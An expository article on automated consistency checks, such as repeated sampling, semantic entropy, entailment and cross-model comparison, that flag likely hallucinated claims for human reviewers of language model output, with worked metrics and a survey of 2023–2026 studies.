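# Automated consistency checks as aids to human reviewers of language model outputs

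## The reviewer's problem and the three kinds of check

Automated consistency checks are programs that mark the statements in a language model's output that are most likely to be wrong, so that a reviewer with little time knows where to look. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reviewer can rarely identify the false ones from the wording alone. The checks therefore compare an answer with other answers from the same model, an answer from a different model, or the documents it should be based on.

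For example, a staff officer might receive a language model's summary of forty overnight reports twenty minutes before the commander's briefing. The summary contains about sixty claims, where a claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false, or as supported or unsupported. The officer has twenty seconds per claim, which is enough time to read it but not to find the report behind it. The officer will check a handful and pass on the rest unchecked, so it matters a great deal which claims the officer chooses to check.

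One wrong claim can do harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report placed components of a nuclear weapons program on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which retells CNN's account, an analyst had asked a chatbot about data related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot made up the nuclear components. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were ready when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation. Many other staff now use such tools. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI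 platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

### False, unsupported and omitted

The chatbot's cargo claim was a fabrication, often called a hallucination. A fabrication is a claim in a model's output that is presented as fact but is false or has no basis in the model's sources. Being false and having no basis are separate faults. Suppose one of the forty reports records fourteen trucks at a bridge. If the summary gives the number as forty, it contradicts its source. If the summary adds that the trucks belong to an armored brigade, and no report names a unit, that claim is unsupported. It may be true, but the officer has no grounds for repeating it. And if the patrol miscounted and there were nine trucks, a summary that repeats "fourteen" is supported but false.

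*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of six detection methods, separates the two faults by the evidence needed to detect them. Finding a conflict with real-world facts typically takes outside knowledge, whereas a conflict with the input can be found by checking the output against the input.

A summary can also mislead by omission. If a report warns that a bridge will not bear heavy trucks and the summary leaves the warning out, every sentence in the summary can be true and supported, yet the reader is still misled. Checks normally put a flag on a claim to signal that it may be wrong. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact leaves no text in the output to verify, so there is no claim to flag.

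Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this matters for medical notes. They paired each clean note with a copy that had one fact removed, or one thing added or altered, and had language models score both against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the models ranked the flawed note below the clean one at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a simpler task, repairing answer keys. Model reviewers caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries experimenters had planted, but only 10% to 15% of the valid entries they had deleted. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective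 errors.

Methods that do find omissions start from the source. Fox and colleagues detected some omissions by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions found 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at 6.2% false alarms. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that learns from clinicians' older summaries which sentences of a patient record tend to matter, then lists those that a model's summary does not cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed a mean of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary among the sentences it listed. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of legal AI, holds that the only way to find an omission is to redo the tool's work. That is slightly too strong, though both of these methods redo part of the work by machine. For the staff officer,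 this means that a summary with no flags may still omit a fact the commander needs.

### What each check compares

A self-consistency check puts the same question to the same model several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. Five answers of "fourteen trucks" raise no warning, but a mixture of fourteen, forty and twelve suggests that the model is guessing. One measure of the disagreement is semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as their meanings diverge. The check needs no source text or second model. Its simpler forms need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial models that users can query but not inspect. The check misses self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives every time.

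A cross-model comparison uses a different model and treats disagreement between the two as a warning. The second model may answer the same question independently, or it may read the first model's claims and judge them. The check requires access to another model and helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Cherif notes that a judging model also tends to hallucinate.

An entailment check tests whether a passage from the source, taken as true, supports each claim in the output. In Cherif's version, a program splits the output into single claims and picks the passage closest in meaning to each. A smaller model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. The check needs both the source text and the right passage from it. The staff officer has the forty reports, so the check is available. It should catch the forty trucks and the armored brigade, but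 it will pass the miscounted fourteen because the report contains that number.

Any of these checks can score a whole answer or each claim separately, and the difference matters more to a reviewer than to a researcher. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), whose *OpenHalDet* benchmark covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, observe that most research still scores the whole response. A warning that a sixty-claim summary contains an error somewhere is little help to the officer, who could have guessed that without the check.

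### How to score a check

Suppose a claim-level check runs over 1,000 claims, about the number in seventeen such summaries, and 50 of those claims are wrong. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the check flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

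Most checks give each claim a score for how suspicious it looks, and someone picks the cutoff above which a claim is flagged. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the quality of the scores without reference to a cutoff. It is the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen wrong claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

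If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores, the AUROC can be calculated directly from the table. Pairing each wrong claim with each correct one gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. In 40 × 855 = 34,200 of these, only the wrong claim has a flag, which is the right order. In another 12,350, both claims have a flag or neither does, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore (34,200 + 6,175) / 47,500 = 0.85. The best of Cherif's six methods, on small models, reached 0.688 over all the test questions together. An AUROC of 0.85 is respectable by comparison, but seven in ten of the flags are on correct claims.

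The cause is the base rate. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each describe one column of the table, and AUROC compares the columns without regard to their size. Precision runs along the top row and mixes them. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same check would have a precision of 89% if half of all claims were wrong and about 7% if one in a hundred were wrong, while its AUROC would stay at 0.85.

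In practice, a precision figure from one setting is a poor guide to another, because test sets and workplaces can differ widely in how many errors they contain. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that *HaluEval*, a common test set, is balanced between right and wrong answers, whereas real material is skewed. In Cherif's experiments, the base rate ranged from 2.5% on one set of questions to 93% on another. For medical summaries, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research in that area, gives published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

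Researchers still have a good reason to prefer AUROC: it is robust when right and wrong answers are unequal in number, which makes checks easier to compare across datasets. Li and colleagues make it their main measure, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) adopts it partly for this robustness. But the same robustness means the staff officer cannot tell from AUROC how many flags will be false. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports a measure based on precision, since fabricated words are rare within an answer.

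Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) give a real example of the gap in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models to find the token, a word or piece of a word, at which a fabrication begins. In the test data for SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) began a fabrication. Their simplest classifier had an AUROC of 0.90. It found 39% of these tokens with a precision of 32%, so about two in three flags were false, even though the counts imply a false-alarm rate of only about 2%. A reviewer working claim by claim might fare better, since claims are much larger than tokens and some of the false flags may have landed a word late, inside a fabrication. But when fabrications are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can still make most flags false.

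A check with low precision can still be useful. With the counts in the table, an officer who opens only flagged claims finds an error in roughly one of every three or four, compared with one in twenty if the officer picked claims at random.

### Three ways to use a check

How much these numbers matter depends on how the officer uses the output. One option is to use the scores as a reading order, starting with the most suspicious claim and working down until the review budget (the number of claims there is time to check) runs out. False alarms then do little harm beyond wasting time, since a person looks at each claim before anything is done about it.

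A tool can also show the officer a verdict on whether a claim is right or wrong, with or without the evidence behind it. This verdict influences the officer's own judgment. At the precision in the table, an officer who believed every flag would delete 95 correct claims along with the 40 wrong ones. Once officers learn that most flags are false, they may leave real errors in.

The riskiest use is to clear every unflagged claim without review, because misses then matter far more than false alarms. Ten of the 865 unflagged claims in the table are wrong. That is 1.2%, well below the original 5%, but at sixty claims to a summary it still means about six unflagged errors in every ten briefings. An officer can end up using a ranking tool this way without anyone deciding to, by reaching the last flag at minute nineteen and not reading further.

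Whether such checks help therefore depends on whether the signal finds the errors and whether people with the signal let fewer errors through. Researchers can answer the first question from benchmarks, using sensitivity, precision and AUROC, without involving reviewers. The second requires experiments on reliance, meaning how people act on a machine's output or verdict. Williams proposes measuring reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A check with an excellent AUROC could leave the rate at which reviewers catch incorrect output unchanged, or lower it, if they read less carefully wherever they see no flag.

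## Tests of repeated sampling from one model

A self-consistency check assumes that a model's answers vary more between attempts when it has not learned the relevant facts well. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are two widely tested methods of scoring this variation. Both are better at finding errors that change between attempts than errors that repeat, so their value to a reviewer depends on how many of each kind the model makes.

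### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a check for models whose users see only the text. The program sends the original prompt to the same model 20 more times with the randomness turned up, then compares each sentence of the answer under review with each new sample. The paper tests five methods of comparison. In the most accurate, a language model reads one sample and answers yes or no on whether it supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all the samples.

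Suppose the staff officer's summary puts fourteen trucks at the bridge. Of ten fresh summaries, six also give fourteen, three give forty and one gives twelve. Four of the ten do not support the sentence, so it scores 0.4. If the officer's summary had given forty, the sentence would have scored 0.7.

The yes-or-no method needs many calls to a large model. A cheaper version uses a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. From the small model's raw scores for entailment, *z*ₑ, and contradiction, *z*_c, the program computes

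P(contradiction) = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*_c))

and averages this probability over the samples.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found errors in 73% of the sentences. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as the cutoff is loosened to catch more of the errors. Flagging sentences at random would score 73, the percentage that contained errors. The yes-or-no version scored 93.4, and the version that needs less computation scored 92.5. The best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities was 87.5.

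High precision is easy to achieve when three in four sentences are wrong. A harder test excluded the passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and looked for wholly wrong sentences in the rest. This is closer to the officer's problem of finding a few bad claims in a mostly usable summary. The yes-or-no version had an average precision of 53% on this test, against a chance level of 30%, so on average nearly half its flags were false.

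### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) starts from the problem that entropy, a standard measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads, comes out too high if a program treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

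Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the question to the model several times, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Fourteen trucks" and "there were 14 trucks" pass in both directions. "Fourteen trucks" also entails "more than ten trucks", but the reverse fails, so those two go in separate groups.
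3. Compute *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group and the sum runs over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues get *p* by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers in a group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that simply counts the answers. It works on models that reveal only their text, and it performed about as well. Applied to the ten truck counts, it gives:

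| Answer | Times given | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourteen | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Forty | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Twelve | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The result is 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers form a single group with *p* = 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero, whether fourteen is right or the model misreads the report in the same way ten times.

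Entropy is measured for the question as a whole, so "fourteen" and "forty" both score 0.90 here, whereas SelfCheckGPT gave them 0.4 and 0.7.

The grouping step can go wrong too. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the program correctly judged whether answers had the same meaning 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the question set. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in different groups and raised a false alarm.

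Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true. This was a strong result for 2024, but the models answered without the source passages, unlike the officer's model, which is given the forty reports. The researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

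They aimed to catch only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

### Checking single claims in a long text

Resampling a whole summary is a poor way to test one claim in it, because the new summary may not mention the bridge. Under SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no method, a sample that never mentions the trucks doesn't support the sentence, so it raises the sentence's inconsistency score even without contradicting it. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with biographies. When they regenerated a sentence, one sample would describe the person's family and the next would describe the person's profession.

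In one method, a language model splits a text into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "How many trucks did the patrol see at the bridge?" The model that wrote the text then answers each question three times, with the text before the claim in its prompt. For each question, a program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. It then averages the results over the six questions.

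The test used 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and 45 of the claims were false. The method had a clearly higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's errors came from its question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of the claim.

This method is expensive. Each claim takes two calls to write the questions and eighteen to answer them, so a sixty-claim summary needs about 1,200 calls, plus the entailment comparisons. SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples would need 20 new summaries and, at one claim per sentence, 1,200 yes-or-no questions. Running many of these calls at the same time might keep the officer's wait short, but it wouldn't lower the cost. Fewer samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues cut the samples from 20 to 4, the correlation between their scores for whole passages and human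 ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

The extra calls do not always improve accuracy. Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark included perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a single answer are under the model that wrote it. On question answering, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76 across four models. For each model, it beat both semantic entropy and the inference-model version of SelfCheckGPT, which each used five samples. However, perplexity requires the model's word probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

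### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested cases where the central assumption fails because the model repeats the same wrong answer. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then drew 15 more samples for each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as guessing (0.5) and often worse.

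Much of this drop follows from the definition. An error that never varies has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower than that. Some correct answers vary a little, so they look more suspicious than the repeated errors, and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

The results for methods that do not compare samples are therefore more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors are thus also harder to detect with other signals from the same model, though the trained classifiers still find many of them. Tan and colleagues improved on these classifiers by adding a second model.

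Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors in total, but a larger share of those errors were undetectable by repeated sampling.

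Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, found that the share also depends on the model. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking each factual question three times and keeping the questions that a model got wrong every time. They classed an error as hard to detect when at least two of the three wrong answers agreed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. Hard-to-detect errors made up 59% to 77% of the total for three models, but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream, which generates text by a different process, diffusion.

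The questions alone do not explain the difference. Dream and another diffusion model, LLaDA, failed on 347 of the same questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA mostly repeated one answer while Dream's answers scattered, and the reverse happened on only 17.

Darshan and colleagues acknowledge the circularity in this kind of test. Their disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on the scattered errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on the repeated ones, but they had also used agreement to define the two groups. When they kept the groups fixed and measured the spread of the full responses in other ways, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, though it remained above zero for every model and question set. Their threshold of two matching answers out of three is also much looser than Tan's sixteen out of sixteen, and much easier to meet by luck. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors a check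 with ten or twenty samples would miss.

### Consistency and correctness

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude more broadly that detectors of this kind measure consistency rather than correctness. They argue that without outside knowledge, a method can use only the model's own confidence or consistency.

Researchers gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for instance with the options in a different order. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, overall accuracy barely changed between forms, yet most of the larger models they list changed their answer to at least half of the questions. The researchers then computed four detection scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. For each of the twelve combinations of score and benchmark, they tested whether the average score differed between answers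 that stayed the same across forms and answers that changed, and whether it differed between right and wrong answers. The first difference was significant at the 5% level in eleven combinations, and the second in six.

Six out of twelve is too many to support the words "not correctness". The score based on SelfCheckGPT separated right from wrong answers on two of the three benchmarks. The test also compared averages across models, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores may predict whether individual answers are correct better than this comparison shows. The models were old by 2026, and consistency under reworded prompts is not quite the same as consistency under repeated sampling. The evidence fits the weaker claim that these checks measure consistency, which is a sign of correctness only to the extent that a model's errors differ from one answer to the next.

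A flag is therefore more informative to a reviewer than the absence of one. If a model repeats 60% of its errors in every sample, a check that catches all the other errors has a sensitivity of only 40%. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, it would leave 30 of the 50 wrong claims unflagged. More samples would not help, because the model would repeat the same errors in those too.

### Why scores differ between benchmarks

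Later tests of semantic entropy have mostly produced lower scores than the 0.790 reported in 2024. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on seven question sets and reports a pooled AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and about 0.58 for its versions of SelfCheckGPT. Cherif, using models of only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, found that semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

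| Test | Material | Semantic entropy, AUROC | SelfCheckGPT type, AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Questions answered from memory | 0.79 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Question answering | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.51–0.61 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Summaries | 0.52–0.56 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Bera and colleagues | Seven question sets, pooled | 0.60 | 0.58 |
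| Tan and colleagues | Inconsistent errors only | 0.82–0.92 | not tested |
| Tan and colleagues | Self-consistent errors only | 0.36–0.54 | not tested |

The mix of errors could account for much of the spread. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so a check's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. A check with an AUROC of 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on errors that repeat would score 0.81 on a benchmark where 20% of the errors repeat. It would score about 0.59, little better than chance, on a benchmark where 70% repeat.

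Benchmarks differ in their mix of persistent errors and guesses. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, persisted however they arranged the prompt, while errors on Med-HALT looked much more like guesses. Models scored about equally badly on both. The mix cannot be the whole explanation, though. A classifier that Bera and colleagues trained on 31 signals, including several kinds of consistency, did better on TruthfulQA than on any of their other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.75.

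Repeated sampling is also less effective at detecting errors on yes-or-no questions, because all wrong answers to a question are the same and errors therefore produce little disagreement between samples. The 31-signal classifier scored only 0.54 on BoolQ, a set of such questions. It scored only 0.56 on a set that included questions with no answer in the source, because the model kept inventing answers with no sign of uncertainty.

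Summaries have the opposite problem because they usually state several facts, so two good ones seldom entail each other in both directions. If all five samples fall into separate groups, the entropy is ln 5, about 1.61, whether or not the summary is sound. This probably explains part of semantic entropy's near-chance score on summaries, since Li and colleagues scored whole responses rather than individual claims. Their results for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents are not encouraging, and they are the closest in this table to the officer's task.

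The tests also differed in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Tan and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature than Farquhar and colleagues, which makes answers agree more often. Kuhn and colleagues found that the choice of temperature could matter a good deal, but Farquhar and colleagues found that such details made little difference.

Labels also vary in quality. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its text was not similar enough to a reference answer, which can mislabel a correct answer that is worded unusually. Their combined classifier scored 0.81 on all seven sets pooled but only 0.54 to 0.75 within single sets. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% across sets, so some of the 0.81 may come from distinguishing easy sets from hard ones, which would not help a reviewer choose among the claims in a single summary.

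Language seems to affect the detectors less than it affects the models they check. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* compares detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models answered far less accurately in the languages with less training text, but the drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller. In every language, however, detectors that read the model's internal activations did better than those that compared samples.

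### Later claims in a long answer

Unlike a short answer, a long one can contain fabrications that build on earlier ones, because the model writes each sentence with its previous sentences as input. For example, if the model invents an armored brigade in a summary, it may later invent a commander for it.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy still works on these follow-on errors. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers to open questions, and another model checked the claims by searching the web. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.71.

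Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on later fabrications in a run than on the first. A cutoff high enough to avoid false alarms would therefore tend to catch the first fabrication and miss more of the later ones. There were 10,900 later fabrications and 2,858 first ones. The ratio fell as models grew, from about six to one in the smallest model to about two to one in the largest.

Chakrabarti calls this blindness, which overstates the result, since the entropy fell by only about a third. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. Without the scores of supported claims from the same answers, nobody can calculate the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate or the AUROC. Still, the pattern gives the officer a practical reason to keep reading after finding a fabrication, even if the next few claims have no flags.

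Chakrabarti's models wrote from memory, and the paper excludes summaries and other text based on sources. Farquhar's biographies also came from memory and averaged only about 440 characters. None of the studies cited here tested repeated sampling on a summary of many long reports or used a model released in late 2026. The newest models in these tests belong to the Qwen3 family, and the open models had at most 72 billion parameters. If the trend that Tan and colleagues observed has continued, current models make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them across samples, which would make a check that flags nothing less reassuring than the older AUROC figures suggest.

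## Tests of comparison between models

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that a model makes every time, but a different model may not make that error. Companies train their models on different text and tune them in different ways, so one model may get a date right where another always gets it wrong. The value of a cross-model comparison therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Published figures for this range from under 10% to 87%, partly because they measure different things.

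### Calling a second model only for uncertain answers

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate how much self-consistency checks could improve. The network predicted errors from the pattern of agreement among one model's samples, and the best existing scores already performed nearly as well. Adding answers from a second model improved the network's predictions, even in some cases where the second model was weaker.

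A second model adds cost, so they proposed a method in two stages:

1. Sample the first model ten times and compute the average disagreement between pairs of answers, from 0 (all the same) to 1.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, accept the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, flag it.
3. If the score is in between, sample the second model ten times. Flag the answer if the average disagreement between the two models' answers is above a third threshold.

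The ten truck counts in the earlier example were fourteen six times, forty three times and twelve once. If the program compares every answer with all ten, 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of the 100 comparisons match, so the score, which is the share that don't match, is 0.54. If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.7, the score would fall between them and the program would call the second model.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairings of five models on short factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the question set. Keeping 95% of that gain meant calling the second model on 72% to 87% of the questions, which avoided only 13% to 28% of the calls. Setting the thresholds for when to call the second model also requires questions with known answers, which a staff office may not have for its own reports.

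The method cannot catch an error that the first model repeats every time, and this matters more than the method's cost. If the first model wrongly answers "forty" ten times out of ten, the score is 0 and the program accepts the answer without sending the question to the second model. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent answer is only likely to be right. But self-consistency checks already miss these repeated errors, so a second model is most needed for them.

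Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, criticize the rule on these grounds. They sampled five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how much each model's answers differed from the other models' answers, beyond how much its own answers varied. This measure separated wrong answers from right ones best when a model's own answers were most consistent, and less well as they began to vary. A score combining this measure with self-consistency ranked errors better than self-consistency alone. It uses two answers from each of five models, the same number of samples as ten answers from one model. It was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. For the staff officer, this suggests sending the second model narrow questions about the claims that passed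 the first check.

### Having a second model read the answer

The second model can also score the first model's answer instead of writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure how improbable each word of the answer is under the second model. In their example, a model wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model assigns "1942" a low probability, which raises the warning score. This score is again based on perplexity, but computed under a model that did not write the answer.

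On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. But when Qwen2.5 7B read Llama 3 8B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.77, lower than the 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. Gorbett and Jana note that methods in which the second model generates its own answers can be more accurate, but take ten to a hundred times as much computation, or more.

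Tan and colleagues went further into the second model. Their cross-model probe is a classifier trained on the second model's internal activations as it reads the first model's answer. The final score is a weighted average,

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe),

with the weight λ chosen on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 with the first model's probe alone to 0.81–0.93 with both. When the probes had trained on one question set and faced another, it rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, which is probably nearer to what a user with unfamiliar material could expect.

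In a smaller comparison using answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the size of the second model mattered more than its family. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 with another Qwen and to 0.845 with a Llama. Models of about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama. With the large Qwen, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's probe. The method needs labeled training data and access to activations, so it cannot be used on a model that is available only through a commercial service.

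### Why shared errors matter more than accuracy

It is tempting to choose the most accurate second model available. But a comparison misses an error only when the second model gives the same wrong answer. Let *j* be the share of the first model's errors on which the second model is also wrong, and *m* the share of those joint errors on which the two give the same wrong answer. If the program flags every disagreement,

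sensitivity = 1 − *jm*.

Suppose the first model makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, the illustrative figure from the earlier example, and the officer can compare it with either of two other models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on the 1,000 claims | 92% | 96% |
| First model's errors that it also gets wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Errors on which it gives the same wrong answer | 5 | 30 |
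| Errors flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Correct claims flagged, out of 950 | 70 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Precision | 39% | 67% |

Model B makes half as many mistakes as Model A but exposes fewer than half as many of the first model's errors. Its accuracy does reduce false alarms, because the second model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a correct claim. Accuracy also limits *j*, since a model that made only five mistakes could share at most five with the first model. Within that limit, the number of errors that get through depends on how many mistakes the two models share.

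### How often models make the same mistake

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures.

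Two studies found results closer to Kim's. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, and they usually repeated these answers when sampled again. This is evidence that different models can share confident errors, although each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

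| Test | Form of answer | Cases counted | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tan and colleagues | Free text | One model wrong in every sample | 9.6% | not given |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Four options | Both models wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Mostly ten options | Both models wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Ding | Four options | Both models wrong | 50–71% | 27–38% |
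| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Models that failed the question | 87% | not given |

Much of the conflict comes from counting different cases. Kim's 60% is an estimate of *m*, because it excludes every question that either model got right. Tan's 9.6% is closer to *jm*, because it counts all of one model's repeated errors, including those where the other model was right. The two figures could describe the same pair of models. If *m* is 60% and the second model is wrong on 16% of the first one's errors, *jm* is 9.6%. If the second model is wrong on half of them, the comparison misses 30% of the errors.

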